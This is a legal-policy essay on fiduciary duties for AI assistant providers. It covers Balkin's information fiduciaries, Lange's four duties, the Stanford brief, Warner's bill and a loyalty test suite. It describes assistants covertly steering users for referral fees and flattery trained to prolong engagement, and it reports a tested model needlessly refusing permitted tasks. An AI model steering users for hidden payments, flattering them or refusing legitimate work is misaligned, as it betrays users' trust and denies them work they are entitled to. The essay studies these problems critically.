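In most business dealings, each side looks after itself. A landlord may ask Nadia for €1,090 for a flat worth €950, and she may refuse. A fiduciary has to meet a higher standard. In TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties*, the law professor Daniel Solove quotes Judge Benjamin Cardozo's 1928 description of it: "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive".

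Four features usually mark a fiduciary relationship, and a trustee who manages a child's inheritance shows all of them. The trustee has discretionary power, because nobody dictates each investment. The child is vulnerable to bad decisions and relies on the trustee to make good ones. The trustee has also undertaken to act for the child. Power alone isn't enough, as Lange points out. Employers have discretionary control over matters central to their employees' welfare, but they aren't fiduciaries because they haven't undertaken to act for their employees.

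Trustees owe these duties as soon as they take up the role. In less familiar cases, courts look at how the relationship works in practice, and Solove stresses that the list of fiduciary relationships is open. The relationship between an assistant's provider and its user isn't on the list, so the argument for adding it has to rest on the facts of that relationship.

Fiduciary duties are most useful where supervision is weakest. Cheong, Hua and colleagues note in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that these duties let people trust human agents even when they can't watch them closely.

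### Why the duty falls on the company

A language model cannot pay damages or lose a licence, so a duty placed on the software would bind nobody. Many laws also depend on a wrongdoer's intent, so a company could escape them by leaving its decisions to a program that has no intentions in the human sense.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose two ways to assign liability for the actions of AI programs, which lack intentions. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it could ignore intentions and compare the conduct with an objective standard, such as reasonable care. Either way, the people and companies that design, train and use the program would be liable.

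The law sometimes requires proof of what a person actually intended in order to protect freedom. In the United States, prosecutors in a case about online threats must show that the accused understood they were frightening someone, because a stricter rule could deter people from lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason doesn't apply to today's programs, which have no liberty to protect and, unlike people, can't be deterred from speaking by such a rule.

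Ayres and Balkin argue for the general principle that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. On this principle, Nadia's provider can't keep a secret €200 fee that a human adviser would have to give up. Where a program performs a fiduciary's functions, they would hold the company to the highest standard of care.

Several companies are often involved in providing an assistant, since one may train the base model, another adapt it and a third offer it to the public. Ayres and Balkin would match each company's duty to its part in the process. Lange likewise holds the company that controls a decision responsible for it, and companies that share control share the duties. Lange leaves open who owes which duties when users run an open model on their own computers.

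Outsiders who induce a fiduciary to breach a duty can also be liable. Solove cites a 1965 case in which a court held an insurance company liable for inducing a doctor to break a patient's confidence. If Nadia's provider were her fiduciary, the letting agency that paid the provider to favour its flats might also be liable to her.

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that a fiduciary duty would bind the companies that design and deploy assistants. This answers the objection that an assistant is a tool and nobody expects loyalty from a tool. Erickson adds that an assistant differs from other tools because it advises on every part of life and adapts to one person's psychology. The first answer is enough by itself, because a bank has duties to the customer whose valuables are in its vault, even though the vault is only a tool.

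### Balkin's information fiduciaries

Scholars applied fiduciary law to personal data long before people had AI assistants. Ian Kerr argued in 2001 that some online services already had a fiduciary relationship with their users, and Solove proposed in 2004 extending that relationship to companies that hold personal information in general. Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, developed the best-known version of the idea, which he first published in 2014 and restated in Balkin (2015). He described an *information fiduciary* as a company that owes its users special duties because of the personal information they entrust to it.

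Balkin's *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) lists three duties: confidentiality, care and loyalty. The duties also "run with the data", so a company must make sure that anyone it shares the data with is equally trustworthy and under the same legal duties. Under this rule, the buyer of Character.AI's chats would have inherited the seller's obligations, instead of merely declaring itself committed to existing privacy standards.

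The fiduciary model would also limit what governments can obtain. Under the *third-party doctrine* in US law, people generally lose constitutional protection for information they give to someone else. Balkin would make an exception for information fiduciaries, so the government would need a warrant to read what they hold. It would then be harder to argue that a chat is unprotected because the provider's privacy policy allows disclosure, though conversations with Claude still wouldn't have attorney-client privilege.

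Balkin designed the theory partly to survive challenges under the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. A technology company could argue that a law restricting what it does with data restricts its speech. Balkin replies that the government can regulate people more heavily when they are in special relationships of trust. For example, a doctor who reveals a patient's illness can't usually use free speech as a defense.

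### Khan and Pozen's objections

Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen agree with Balkin in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that large online platforms do harm that the law should address, but they doubt that fiduciary duties are the right response. In *Balkanization on Balkinization* (2019), a post on Balkin's blog, Pozen called the proposal flawed and "likely beyond repair".

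A company's directors already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders, and what is good for users can be bad for profits. Khan and Pozen argue that owing duties to both groups would divide the directors' loyalties. They expect shareholders to come first under the law of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, unless legislators intervene.

Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that Delaware lets directors pursue profit only within the law. A director who intentionally makes the company break a legal duty can be liable, even if the breach was profitable. So if the law forbade secret referral fees, the directors of Nadia's provider could not accept the €200 to benefit shareholders, just as they could not evade tax to benefit them. Tuch adds that financial companies have long operated under similar duties, and courts have not found the conflict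 that Khan and Pozen predict.

Tuch's reply works well for clear prohibitions but less well for a general duty to serve users' interests. Someone has to decide what such a duty requires, and directors who answer to shareholders have a reason to choose the interpretation that costs the company least.

One objection is that the duty is vague. Khan and Pozen find many "tensions and ambiguities" in the theory, and Tuch accepts that its supporters need to be more specific. An interview with Pozen in the Los Angeles Review of Books raised the question of when free platforms are con artists and when worries about their business should go far beyond deception. If the duty forbids only fraud, it would cover a provider that secretly changed Nadia's rent limit to €1,400, but it might not cover one that favoured the agency's €1,090 flat. If it forbids everything that isn't best for users, few companies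 could know whether they were complying.

Solove replies, in a separate post for TeachPrivacy, that Khan and Pozen took the idea "far too literally" and that its value lies in helping to develop privacy law. That may be so, but a provider still needs to know whether it can take the €200. Harold Feld's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties*, published by the LPE Project, is more practical. It observed that no court had yet recognised an information fiduciary, and argued that the idea was most useful as a framework for legislation, which can name particular practices. Some vagueness is worth keeping, though. Lange argues that a party with very broad discretion needs open-ended duties, and a list of forbidden practices written in 2019 would probably not have mentioned an assistant that uses someone's stored plans to time a sale.

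In *Symposium*, a summary of their article, Khan and Pozen point out that advertisers were Facebook's only paying customers. The company therefore had little economic reason to put users first, and a real duty of loyalty would have required it to dismantle its main source of income. They report that Balkin had ruled out such a requirement.

Balkin acknowledges in *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain* that exchanging data for free services encourages companies to "surveil, addict, and manipulate" their users. By 2020 he was saying that the fiduciary model would transform existing business models, which is closer to Khan and Pozen's position than the view they attributed to him. Tuch argues that a strong temptation to exploit people is a reason to impose fiduciary duties, since someone with no such temptation hardly needs them. If a company had to reorganise as a result, the question would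 be whether the change was desirable.

Tuch shows that self-interest doesn't make a duty inappropriate, but not that the duty will be effective when a company's whole income depends on breaking it. Khan and Pozen's doubt remains strong in that case.

Khan and Pozen fear that politicians who adopted fiduciary duties would feel they had dealt with the platforms and would not pursue stronger regulation, leaving the platforms' size and market power untouched. Balkin answers that the fiduciary model is no substitute for competition law and that reformers must pursue several kinds of reform. In the same essay, he proposes that platforms keep their broad US legal immunity for what users post only if they accept fiduciary duties, let other companies' services connect to theirs, and allow regulators to inspect their algorithms.

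Nobody can settle this disagreement by argument, because it is about what legislators would do after passing such a law. The proposal never became established law, so it has had little chance to displace stronger measures or help bring them about.

### Why assistants may fit better than platforms

In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), Marks argues that Balkin's proposal failed because platforms were the wrong target. Fiduciary law has always required a defined purpose, a real delegation of power and a vulnerability that comes from trust. Someone scrolling through Facebook hasn't asked it to do anything in particular. Companies market AI systems as advisers, therapists, agents and companions, and so cultivate the features that platforms lacked.

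Khan and Pozen contrasted Facebook with doctors and lawyers on several points. Nadia's assistant is closer to the professionals on some of them.

| | Facebook, as Khan and Pozen describe it | Nadia's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgment | Gives access to a network | Compares flats and recommends one to her |
| Need for personal data | Collects far more than the service needs | Needs her rent limit and diagnosis to choose well, but not everything it stores |
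| Informed consent | Over two-thirds of users don't know that it classifies their interests | She can read a summary, but not how the system selects entries |
| Source of income | Advertisers | Often subscriptions, but also ads or referral fees |

The first two rows support Marks. The third doesn't, since Nadia understands her assistant hardly any better than Facebook's users understand Facebook. Whether the fourth does depends on the company. A provider that earns its money from subscriptions has a better reason to please its users than Facebook had, though it still gains by keeping them subscribed.

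Marks also addresses how to tell when an AI system performs fiduciary functions, whereas Ayres and Balkin say only what standard applies when it does. Under this approach, a court would look at how the company designed and markets the system, how the system presents itself in conversation and how people actually rely on it. The cases Marks describes range from systems that companies deliberately sell for roles fiduciaries usually fill to systems that users credit with an authority the systems never claimed.

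The company that deploys the system would owe the user loyalty, care and confidentiality within the scope of what the system took on, but it wouldn't become the user's doctor. Loyalty would rule out kickbacks, so Nadia's provider could not keep the €200. Marks thinks courts can begin recognizing these duties now, without new legislation, because they have always identified new fiduciary relationships from the facts.

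Erickson gives more weight to the assistant's manner. In Erickson's account of *fiduciary design*, companies acquire these responsibilities when they build assistants that behave like human advisers and so signal understanding and competence. This explains why the provider of a chatty companion app should owe users more than the provider of a search box. But the case should not rest entirely on manner, because an assistant that answered only in tables could still choose Nadia's flat, store her limit and hide the fee.

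### Lange's argument, premise by premise

Lange's article of August 2026 contains the most complete version of the argument. In simplified form, with "provider" for whichever company has control, it runs:

1. A party owes fiduciary duties if it has discretionary control over interests central to someone's welfare, that person is vulnerable to its choices and relies on its judgment, and it has undertaken, expressly or by implication, to act in that person's interest.
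2. The provider of an assistant in long-term use controls how it behaves, what it remembers and when it changes, all of which affect the user's decisions, time and mental health.
3. Users can't protect themselves against the provider's choices, because they can't see the training, the testing or the plans for updates.
4. Users come to rely on the provider as they share information and adapt the assistant to their needs.
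5. By designing an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user, the provider undertakes to do so.
6. So the provider owes its users fiduciary duties.

The second, third and fourth premises fit Nadia's situation well. Being able to turn memory off or leave doesn't protect her from a hidden fee while she stays, and she would lose fourteen months of accumulated information if she left. The first premise is a fair summary of the law, though lawyers dispute the details. The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise.

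For Lange, a company either is a fiduciary or is not, but the duties can be more or less demanding. The strength of the provider's undertaking depends on what it built the system for, how much personal disclosure the system invites, and how long it is meant to stay in use. The provider of a companion app therefore owes users more than the provider of a work assistant does. The provider of a general assistant also counts as a fiduciary if someone has used the assistant for months, set it up with standing instructions and trusted it with personal details. This scope is narrower than Balkin's because it excludes platforms in general and tools that people use once.

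### What the four duties require

Lange derives four duties from the relationship and proposes measures that a company could take to fulfil them. The table applies them to Nadia.

| Duty | What it governs | Memory | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Whose interests the provider serves | Use her rent limit to find a flat, and not to learn how much she can be made to pay | Don't redesign retrieval to keep her talking or raise sales |
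| Care | Whether it knows enough to decide well | Watch for slow harm, such as recorded limits that creep upwards | Test for gradual drift as well as sudden failure |
| Good faith | Its grounds for using its power | Respect the way she has set up the assistant | Record the reasons for a change and, where possible, let her choose |
| Candour | What it tells her | Don't suggest that the assistant will always remember her if the provider may delete the store | Give notice, reasons, time to leave and, where possible, a portable copy of her history |

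Candour matters most when a provider changes a system that people have come to depend on. Lange cites research on the companion app Replika, which found that the share of posts about mental health in a user community rose roughly fivefold after an unannounced update changed how the companions behaved. A warning at sign-up also can't replace honest behaviour later, because a user told once that the assistant tends to flatter will forget the warning or assume that today's praise is sincere.

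Good faith is the least obvious of the four. Lange imagines a provider that decides its users would be better off with an assistant that resists their requests more often. The provider expects to lose money from the change, announces it in advance and explains why. It has been loyal and candid, and it hasn't been careless. But the update overrides the settings of users who had set up the assistant to work differently. Lange compares this provider to a trustee who invests competently but chooses investments to suit their own ideology. Both use a power for a purpose that the people they serve never authorised.

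The duty applies only once people have started using a system, so a provider may give a new assistant any character it likes. The provider may also change an existing assistant to obey the law, prevent abuse or protect children, as long as that is the real reason for the change.

### Eliminate, neutralise or cease

Fiduciary law is stricter about conflicts of interest than everyday morality. If Nadia's assistant recommended the €950 flat despite the €200 fee, most people would call it loyal. Lange would say the provider had still breached its duty by letting the fee bear on decisions made for her. A trustee who invests trust money in a venture they profit from is in breach even if the venture succeeds. The rule is strict because the weaker party usually can't tell whether a recommendation was honest or paid for.

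Lange therefore adopts a three-step rule. A provider that can eliminate a conflict must do so. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict by keeping it from influencing decisions. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity. The referral fee falls under the first step, because the provider can refuse it. The wish to keep subscribers falls under the second, because no company can stop wanting income. Lange suggests separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design what affects users, having outsiders review the training, and recording why the company made each decision.

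The third step might apply to training. Lange sorts training measures by what they track. Measures that track users' real benefit create no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide, so relying on them is at first a matter of competence, but it becomes disloyal if a company knows they are misleading and doesn't correct them because doing so would reduce engagement. Measures tied to retention or revenue create a direct conflict. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but training an assistant to increase retention builds the provider's interest into how it answers. If engineers can't separate that interest from the answers, the company must stop training on that measure.

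A court may have to consider a similar complaint. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* reports that the insurer Nippon, in a case against OpenAI, alleges that OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to keep users talking so that it could collect training data. A United Nations scientific panel said in July 2026 that chatbots had developed flattery to prolong interactions. Neither statement proves a commercial motive, because, as Lange notes, training on human ratings produces flattery whatever the company's source of income. On Lange's account, however, a user would only have to show that the conflict of interest existed and that the provider failed to deal with it.

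Erickson's rule is milder: a provider may disclose a conflict, eliminate it or refuse to answer. Disclosure is easy and respects the user's choice, but it did not help Herweg's participants, who followed the bank's chatbot just as readily after learning of its interest. Lange's order of steps fits that evidence better, at least for conflicts that a company could easily end.

### A friendly tone and the terms of service

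Whether fiduciary duties would be too weak or too strong for AI is still in dispute. The programme of a workshop by NYU School of Law and GliaNet Alliance, *Fiduciary Duties and AI* (2026), includes a session on the question and lists Marks among the workshop's speakers. Much depends on Lange's fifth premise, which companies' contracts seem to contradict. Loyal Agents (2026), a research project that surveyed terms of service, found that the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok accept no fiduciary duties. OpenAI's business terms and the enterprise terms of xAI, the maker of Grok, expressly disclaim them.

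Lange answers that, under fiduciary law, a party's conduct can amount to an undertaking even where the contract denies it. Marks argues that companies shouldn't be able to cultivate the trust people place in a fiduciary and then disclaim a fiduciary's responsibility in standard terms. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, by contrast, see fiduciary duties as the contract terms the parties would have agreed on if they had bargained. On that view, an explicit disclaimer should count for more, although Nadia never bargained over any terms.

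Tone alone is weak evidence of an undertaking. A car salesman may be warm and attentive, but buyers know he works for the dealer. The assistant differs from the salesman in the task it accepts. When Nadia asks which flat would be best for her, and it answers on the basis of her asthma and her budget, a reasonable person would conclude that it was choosing on her behalf. Ayres and Balkin note that agency law already judges such relationships by what a reasonable person would think, so a court wouldn't need to know what the company privately intended.

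The same test limits the duty. Suppose the assistant opened every search with "I work for letting agencies, and they pay me when you rent". Nadia could no longer reasonably believe it was on her side, however friendly it sounded. A denial of loyalty should count if users see it when they would otherwise rely on the assistant, but not if it appears only in a document they accepted fourteen months ago. Companies could escape the duty by being this frank, but they would lose much of the trust that makes assistants profitable.

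### Whether care requires surveillance

Lange's duty of care includes a duty to look for harm to users. Some harm builds up so slowly that nobody in the conversation notices it, as when a lonely user gradually withdraws from friends, or someone prone to delusions has them confirmed every night. The provider could see the pattern across many users. On Lange's view, a provider that could look for such harm but doesn't breaches this duty, even if it could not have prevented the harm.

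Lange admits that a company can detect what users miss only by observing them more closely, which adds to its power over them. Closer observation is also hard to reconcile with Balkin's duty of confidentiality. For example, the company would be reading about the friend's divorce in Nadia's transcript.

How much watching the duty needs depends on how common the harm is. If a harmful pattern affects 1% of users, a random sample of 1,000 people will contain about ten cases, and the chance that it contains none is:

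0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

A provider could therefore study a small group of volunteers without reading Nadia's chats, though volunteers may differ from other users. If the pattern affects one user in 100,000, the same sample will miss it about 99% of the time. Detecting rare harms requires monitoring many more users, and some of these harms, such as psychosis, are among the most serious. Sampling also shows only that a pattern exists. To help a particular person, the provider has to read that person's chats or have software read them.

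Checking simple facts is less intrusive. A provider could compare recorded rent limits to see whether they drift upwards, without anyone reading a conversation. It could also give every user a tool that runs on their own device and shows how their stored preferences have changed. The tool would show Nadia that her limit had risen by €120 in a year, without her provider needing to know.

Some providers may choose encryption that prevents them from monitoring at all. Lange would allow this if they did it to protect privacy, but not if they did it to avoid knowing about harm, and expects written records to reveal the real reason. But a company will often have both reasons, and its lawyers will write down the privacy one. A more reliable test is whether the encryption also prevents the provider from using the store for advertising. If it does, the provider has given up something valuable for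 its users' privacy. A provider that can still read the store to sell things cannot use privacy to excuse its failure to detect harm.

### Best interests and paternalism

Richards and Hartzog (2022), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, ask whether loyalty should mean obeying people or promising to decide in their best interests. The second meaning risks paternalism. A provider under such a duty might have its assistant refuse to help Nadia resign because staying employed is usually safer.

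Erickson discusses a user who asks for the best vape. Under a strict reading of the duty, the assistant would refuse, because vaping is probably bad for the user. Erickson would have it answer and mention the risks, as a trusted adviser would, and refuse only requests that involve serious wrongs, such as illegal acts. For cases in between, the provider should consider how severe and how likely the harm is, whether it comes at once or over years, and whether it affects anyone else. This is sensible, though it leaves companies plenty of room to be more cautious than is good for their users.

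The better protection is to limit the duty to what the user has entrusted. Richards and Hartzog, whom Solove quotes, would have companies act in people's interests only to the extent that people have exposed themselves to those companies. Nadia disclosed her rent limit, so the provider must not use it against her, but she didn't appoint the provider to decide whether she should change careers. A human agent who thinks an instruction is unwise can warn the client, but disagreeing doesn't give the agent a right to run the client's life.

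Lange's duty of good faith also protects users, because a provider breaches it by making a change for their own good without their authority, even if the provider is right about what is good for them. But this duty can conflict with the duty of care, which requires the provider to act when it finds a harmful pattern. Suppose the provider discovers that many users ask for constant reassurance and become more anxious as a result. If these users can't see what is happening to them, care suggests making the assistant less reassuring, but if they see it and want the reassurance anyway, good faith suggests leaving the assistant as it is. Lange concedes that the developer has to judge which users are which, and would let independent reviewers check that judgment.

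Providers can often avoid the choice by offering a setting. They could tell people what they found, make the less reassuring version the default for new users, and let existing users keep the old one. A setting wouldn't protect someone who is losing touch with reality. Some paternalism will remain in such cases, as it does in medicine, but the fiduciary model at least requires the company to explain its decisions to someone outside it.

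### Whether the extended mind thesis adds anything

None of Lange's premises mentions where a person's mind ends, because fiduciary duties depend on power over another person. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) relies on the same basis even for devices that read signals from the brain. It suggests that legislators recognise the providers of brain-computer interfaces as fiduciaries, and traces the duties of doctors, lawyers and trustees to the power they hold over other people's interests. If the argument doesn't need a claim about where the mind ends for those devices, it doesn't need one for a list of facts about flats.

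The thesis might still affect how serious a breach is. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) defends *cognitive liberty*, a right to control one's own thinking without interference. It holds that even if a system is only scaffolding, anyone who systematically disrupts a person's reasoning with it needs a justification in proportion to what they cut off. How strong that justification must be can depend on how much Nadia relied on the store, which a court could establish from evidence about her daily life. Calling the store part of her mind might make a judge more sympathetic, but it would also give the provider's lawyers a philosophical claim to dispute at length.

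Fiduciary duties also cover entries that the thesis does not. The rent limit Nadia dictated may count as part of her mind, but she can check and correct it herself. The note that she avoids conflict, which she hasn't seen, doesn't count. She most needs a duty of loyalty for that note, because the provider can use it to steer her and she has little chance to object.

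## Turning a duty of loyalty into law and tests

A duty of loyalty would help Nadia only if it were specific enough for a regulator or court to tell when her provider had broken it. Two American documents from the summer of 2026 show how such a duty could be written: the policy brief on conflicts of interest by Genasci Smith and colleagues at Stanford HAI, and a bill by Senator Mark Warner.

### Stanford's four obligations

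Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that telling users about a conflict of interest isn't enough. Disclosure helps people who have the time and skill to evaluate it, and a good alternative if they dislike what they learn. Nadia could learn that the letting agency pays her provider and still not know which flats the assistant passed over. If she lets the assistant act without asking her, it may also accept a website's terms before she reads anything.

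They also doubt that judges will create the duty from existing law. The law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, so the assistant can't legally be Nadia's agent. Her provider probably isn't her agent either, because agency would require her to directly control what it does. They conclude that a legislature or regulator must impose the duty, using agency law as a template. Marks expects courts to recognise AI companies as fiduciaries, and this argument doesn't fully answer that view, because some fiduciaries, such as trustees, aren't agents.

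The brief would place four obligations on the companies that develop and deploy agents:

- Disclose any business relationship, such as a referral fee, that could influence the agent's decisions.
- Don't let the agent steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests.
- Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
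- Get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

A company could break the rule on data even if the user loses nothing. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare this to a lawyer who trades shares on information from a client, which is a breach whether or not the client loses money. They apply the consent rule only to serious actions because an agent that asked about everything would be pointless.

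The duty would apply only while an agent acts with authority the user has delegated, and only within the delegated task. The model for this limit is ERISA, the 1974 US pension law, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. An employer can therefore owe its staff loyalty when it manages their pension fund but not when it negotiates their pay. A provider would owe Nadia loyalty in the flat search she delegated, but not when it set the price of her subscription. Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with healthcare and finance, where companies already balance duties to patients or clients against duties to shareholders.

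### Warner's AI AGENT Act

The discussion draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) approaches loyalty through competition. Large online platforms would have to let people appoint an AI agent to act for them there, even if another company made the agent. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The draft calls the appointed agent a *custodial user agent*. The user must expressly authorise it for a limited range of tasks and must be able to revoke the authority.

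In return for this access, the agent would have to:

- protect the user's data;
- avoid acting in ways that benefit itself at the user's expense, cause foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations;
- use the data only as the delegated service requires, and never for advertising, behavioural profiling or sale;
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person;
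- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request;
- pass its authority to another agent only with the user's express permission, and only if that agent is under the same duties.

A summary from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) calls this a duty of loyalty, although the draft doesn't use the phrase. No contract, terms of service or user consent could waive the duties. This makes the draft stricter than the Stanford proposal, which would allow other uses of data with informed consent. But the draft is weaker on referral fees, because it doesn't expressly require anyone to disclose them.

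The ban on self-dealing also has a gap. It forbids conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent" at the user's expense, but the draft defines that agent as software, and a referral fee benefits the company that provides the software. A court would probably read the ban to cover the company too, since it would otherwise forbid almost nothing, but Congress could remove the doubt by naming the provider.

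Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before their agents could use the platforms' interfaces. The FTC could let them register by declaring that they comply. It or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The FTC could remove a provider that broke the duties, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. People who run an agent for their own use would count as providers, so they would apparently have to register too.

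Warner released the draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), shows that the bill was referred to the Commerce Committee and lists no other sponsor. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the introduced bill includes both the non-waivable duties and the registration system. No further action seems to have followed, and the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

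### What existing laws require instead

No law enacted anywhere is known to impose a general duty of loyalty on AI assistants, though legislatures are passing AI laws so quickly that one could have escaped notice. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counts twelve states that regulated companion chatbots in 2026. All of these laws require chatbots to remind users that they are talking to an AI. Other rules in these laws require chatbots to direct people to help if they express suicidal thoughts. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) likewise describes transparency and safety protocols as the focus of recent state laws. A companion app could follow such rules and still recommend whichever products paid its maker the most.

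Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe its replacement as narrower and mainly about transparency. They also cite the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which forbids the platforms it designates to favour their own offerings. That rule addresses one kind of disloyalty, but not the kind where a provider favours an outside letting agency.

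Pending bills mostly address other problems. The People-First Chatbot Act, in the US House of Representatives, draws on a model bill that legislators have introduced in seven states. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group that helped draft the model bill, wants to stop companies designing chatbots to encourage addiction and unhealthy emotional attachment. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies. But a provider could test an assistant very carefully and still have it favour the agency. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, whereas Warner's would override only those inconsistent with it.

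The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It has penalised companies for exaggerated claims about AI products, including one that advertised an AI lawyer, and its guidelines call for disclosure of payments that affect an endorsement. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the FTC could treat hidden steering as unfair, but whether it will is unclear.

### Testing a promise of loyalty

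Providers could also promise loyalty in their contracts, and outsiders could then test their assistants against that promise. Stanford researchers and Consumer Reports, a US organisation that tests products, have worked on this since a workshop in April 2025. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* proposes independent audits and simulations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also plans a handbook and research on trustmarks, labels showing consumers that a product meets a standard.

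In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) presents a set of tests for the Stanford project. Greenwood suggests that a company can promise specific behaviour without accepting every duty of a fiduciary. It might promise that no seller's commission will influence a recommendation without the user's knowledge. Companies that sell software to law firms already make comparable promises, because a firm that shares files with a supplier not bound to confidentiality could endanger its clients' privilege.

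The 47 scenarios, 40 for consumers and 7 for businesses, each pair a request with a description of what a loyal agent should do. The agent's instructions contained its contractual duties and the user's limits, such as a maximum of $200 per purchase. Seven automated checks tested for particular behaviours, such as giving the user a chance to confirm a purchase. A language model then compared the whole answer with the description. Greenwood tested only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

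| What the test checked | Consumer scenarios passed | Business scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer matched the description | 33 of 40 | 7 of 7 |
| Gave a chance to confirm | 40 of 40 | 7 of 7 |
| Payment from a seller did not influence the answer | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Respected a website's machine-readable terms | 4 of 4 | Not applicable |
| Put the law before company policy | Not applicable | 3 of 3 |

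Greenwood classes all seven failures as refusals of tasks within the agent's authority. When a user asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, the model replied that it could only carry out transactions with certain sellers. It refused to recommend a restaurant for a similar reason. Greenwood attributes the refusals to instructions full of cautious language about duties. A law that punished disloyal acts but ignored needless refusals could encourage the same behaviour in real products.

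Some of the seven are debatable. One user wanted a credit report on a named man to give to a bank, and many people would want an assistant to hesitate over that. In another scenario, the model was expected to disclose a commission that it apparently had no way to know about, because the request never mentioned it.

The perfect score on conflicts of interest is weak evidence of loyalty, because only three scenarios tested for them. A model whose recommendations were determined by commissions half the time would still have a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of passing three independent checks. One of the three passing answers also didn't explicitly disclose the company's links with sellers.

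Greenwood presents the results as a baseline for the method, not a finding about AI agents in general. The scenarios are not a representative sample of real requests, and nobody has measured how much the judging model's verdicts vary between runs. The tests also don't cover deliberate attacks or long conversations.

### Testing months of memory

Each scenario was a single exchange with an agent that had no memory and was given the user's limits in its instructions. Nadia's assistant, by contrast, keeps her limits in a store that it writes itself. If the update procedure U has gradually raised her recorded limit from €1,100 to €1,220, a flat at €1,200 will pass any test that compares the answer with the store, so a fair test has to compare the answer with what Nadia said.

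A tester could look for such changes by simulating a long period of use, which would allow a comparison that is impossible for a real user. Two copies of an assistant would serve the same invented user for 200 sessions, with a referral deal in force for only one copy. The tester would then end the deal, keep asking both copies for flats, and compare what they had stored and what they recommended.

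One pair would prove little, because a model's answers vary by chance. Suppose that after the deal ends, the agency is the top recommendation for 14% of users whose assistants once had the deal and 10% of the others. With n users in each group, the standard error, which measures how much the difference tends to vary by chance, is:

√(0.14 × 0.86/n + 0.10 × 0.90/n)

With 100 users in each group, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, which is larger than the 4-point difference. With 1,000 it is about 1.5 points, so a 4-point difference would be unlikely to arise by chance. The larger test would take 400,000 simulated sessions, which is expensive but feasible for a large provider or a well-funded regulator. Invented users may be more predictable than real ones, so a tester would need to check the results against real users who had agreed to take part.

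### A flat above Nadia's limit

Suppose US law applied to Nadia, and the Stanford obligations and Warner's draft were both in force. She authorises her assistant to find a flat and apply for it on a housing website large enough for the draft to cover. The assistant recommends the agency's flat at €1,180 a month, which is €80 over her limit. It doesn't mention the provider's €200 fee or a similar flat at €950. Nadia trusts that it has checked the price against her limit, lets it apply, and signs a one-year lease. She will pay €2,760 more than she would have for the cheaper flat.

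| Rule | What it would require here | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford: disclosure | Tell Nadia about the fee | The referral contract and the chat |
| Stanford: no harmful steering | Not favour the agency's flat over the one at €950 | Repeated runs of her request with and without the fee |
| Stanford: limited use of data | Use her rent limit only to find a flat, unless she consents to more | Logs showing that the provider passed it to the agency or used it to raise sales |
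| Stanford: consent | Ask before applying, if the law listed housing as high-stakes | No record of her approval |
| Draft Act: directions | Stay within €1,100, or ask her to change the limit | Her original message and the listing |
| Draft Act: no self-dealing | Not favour the agency's flat for the sake of the fee | The same repeated runs, and the referral contract |
| Draft Act: limited use of data | Not use her data for advertising or profiling, even with her consent | The provider's logs |
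| Draft Act: care | Check the rent against her limit | The stored entry and the context the model received |

The easiest claim to prove would be that the assistant ignored her limit, because motive doesn't matter. If she set a limit of €1,100 in her message and the listed price was €1,180, the assistant went against her directions, even if by mistake. The provider might answer that she had since changed her mind, so it matters whether the memory store keeps her original words. If the assistant had pointed out the extra €80 and she had accepted it, this claim would fail, but the claim about the hidden fee would remain.

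To prove that the fee influenced the recommendation, Nadia would need evidence from the provider, including the instructions given to the model, the flats it found and the context c_t it received about her. An expert could then run the request hundreds of times without any mention of the fee to see whether the recommendation changes. If the preference came from training, removing the instruction would change nothing, so the expert would have to compare the agency's flats with identical flats from other landlords.

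The records the draft requires would be of limited help because they cover only actions taken on the user's behalf. They would show the application for the €1,180 flat but not that the assistant had found one at €950. Requiring records of the main alternatives would fill this gap.

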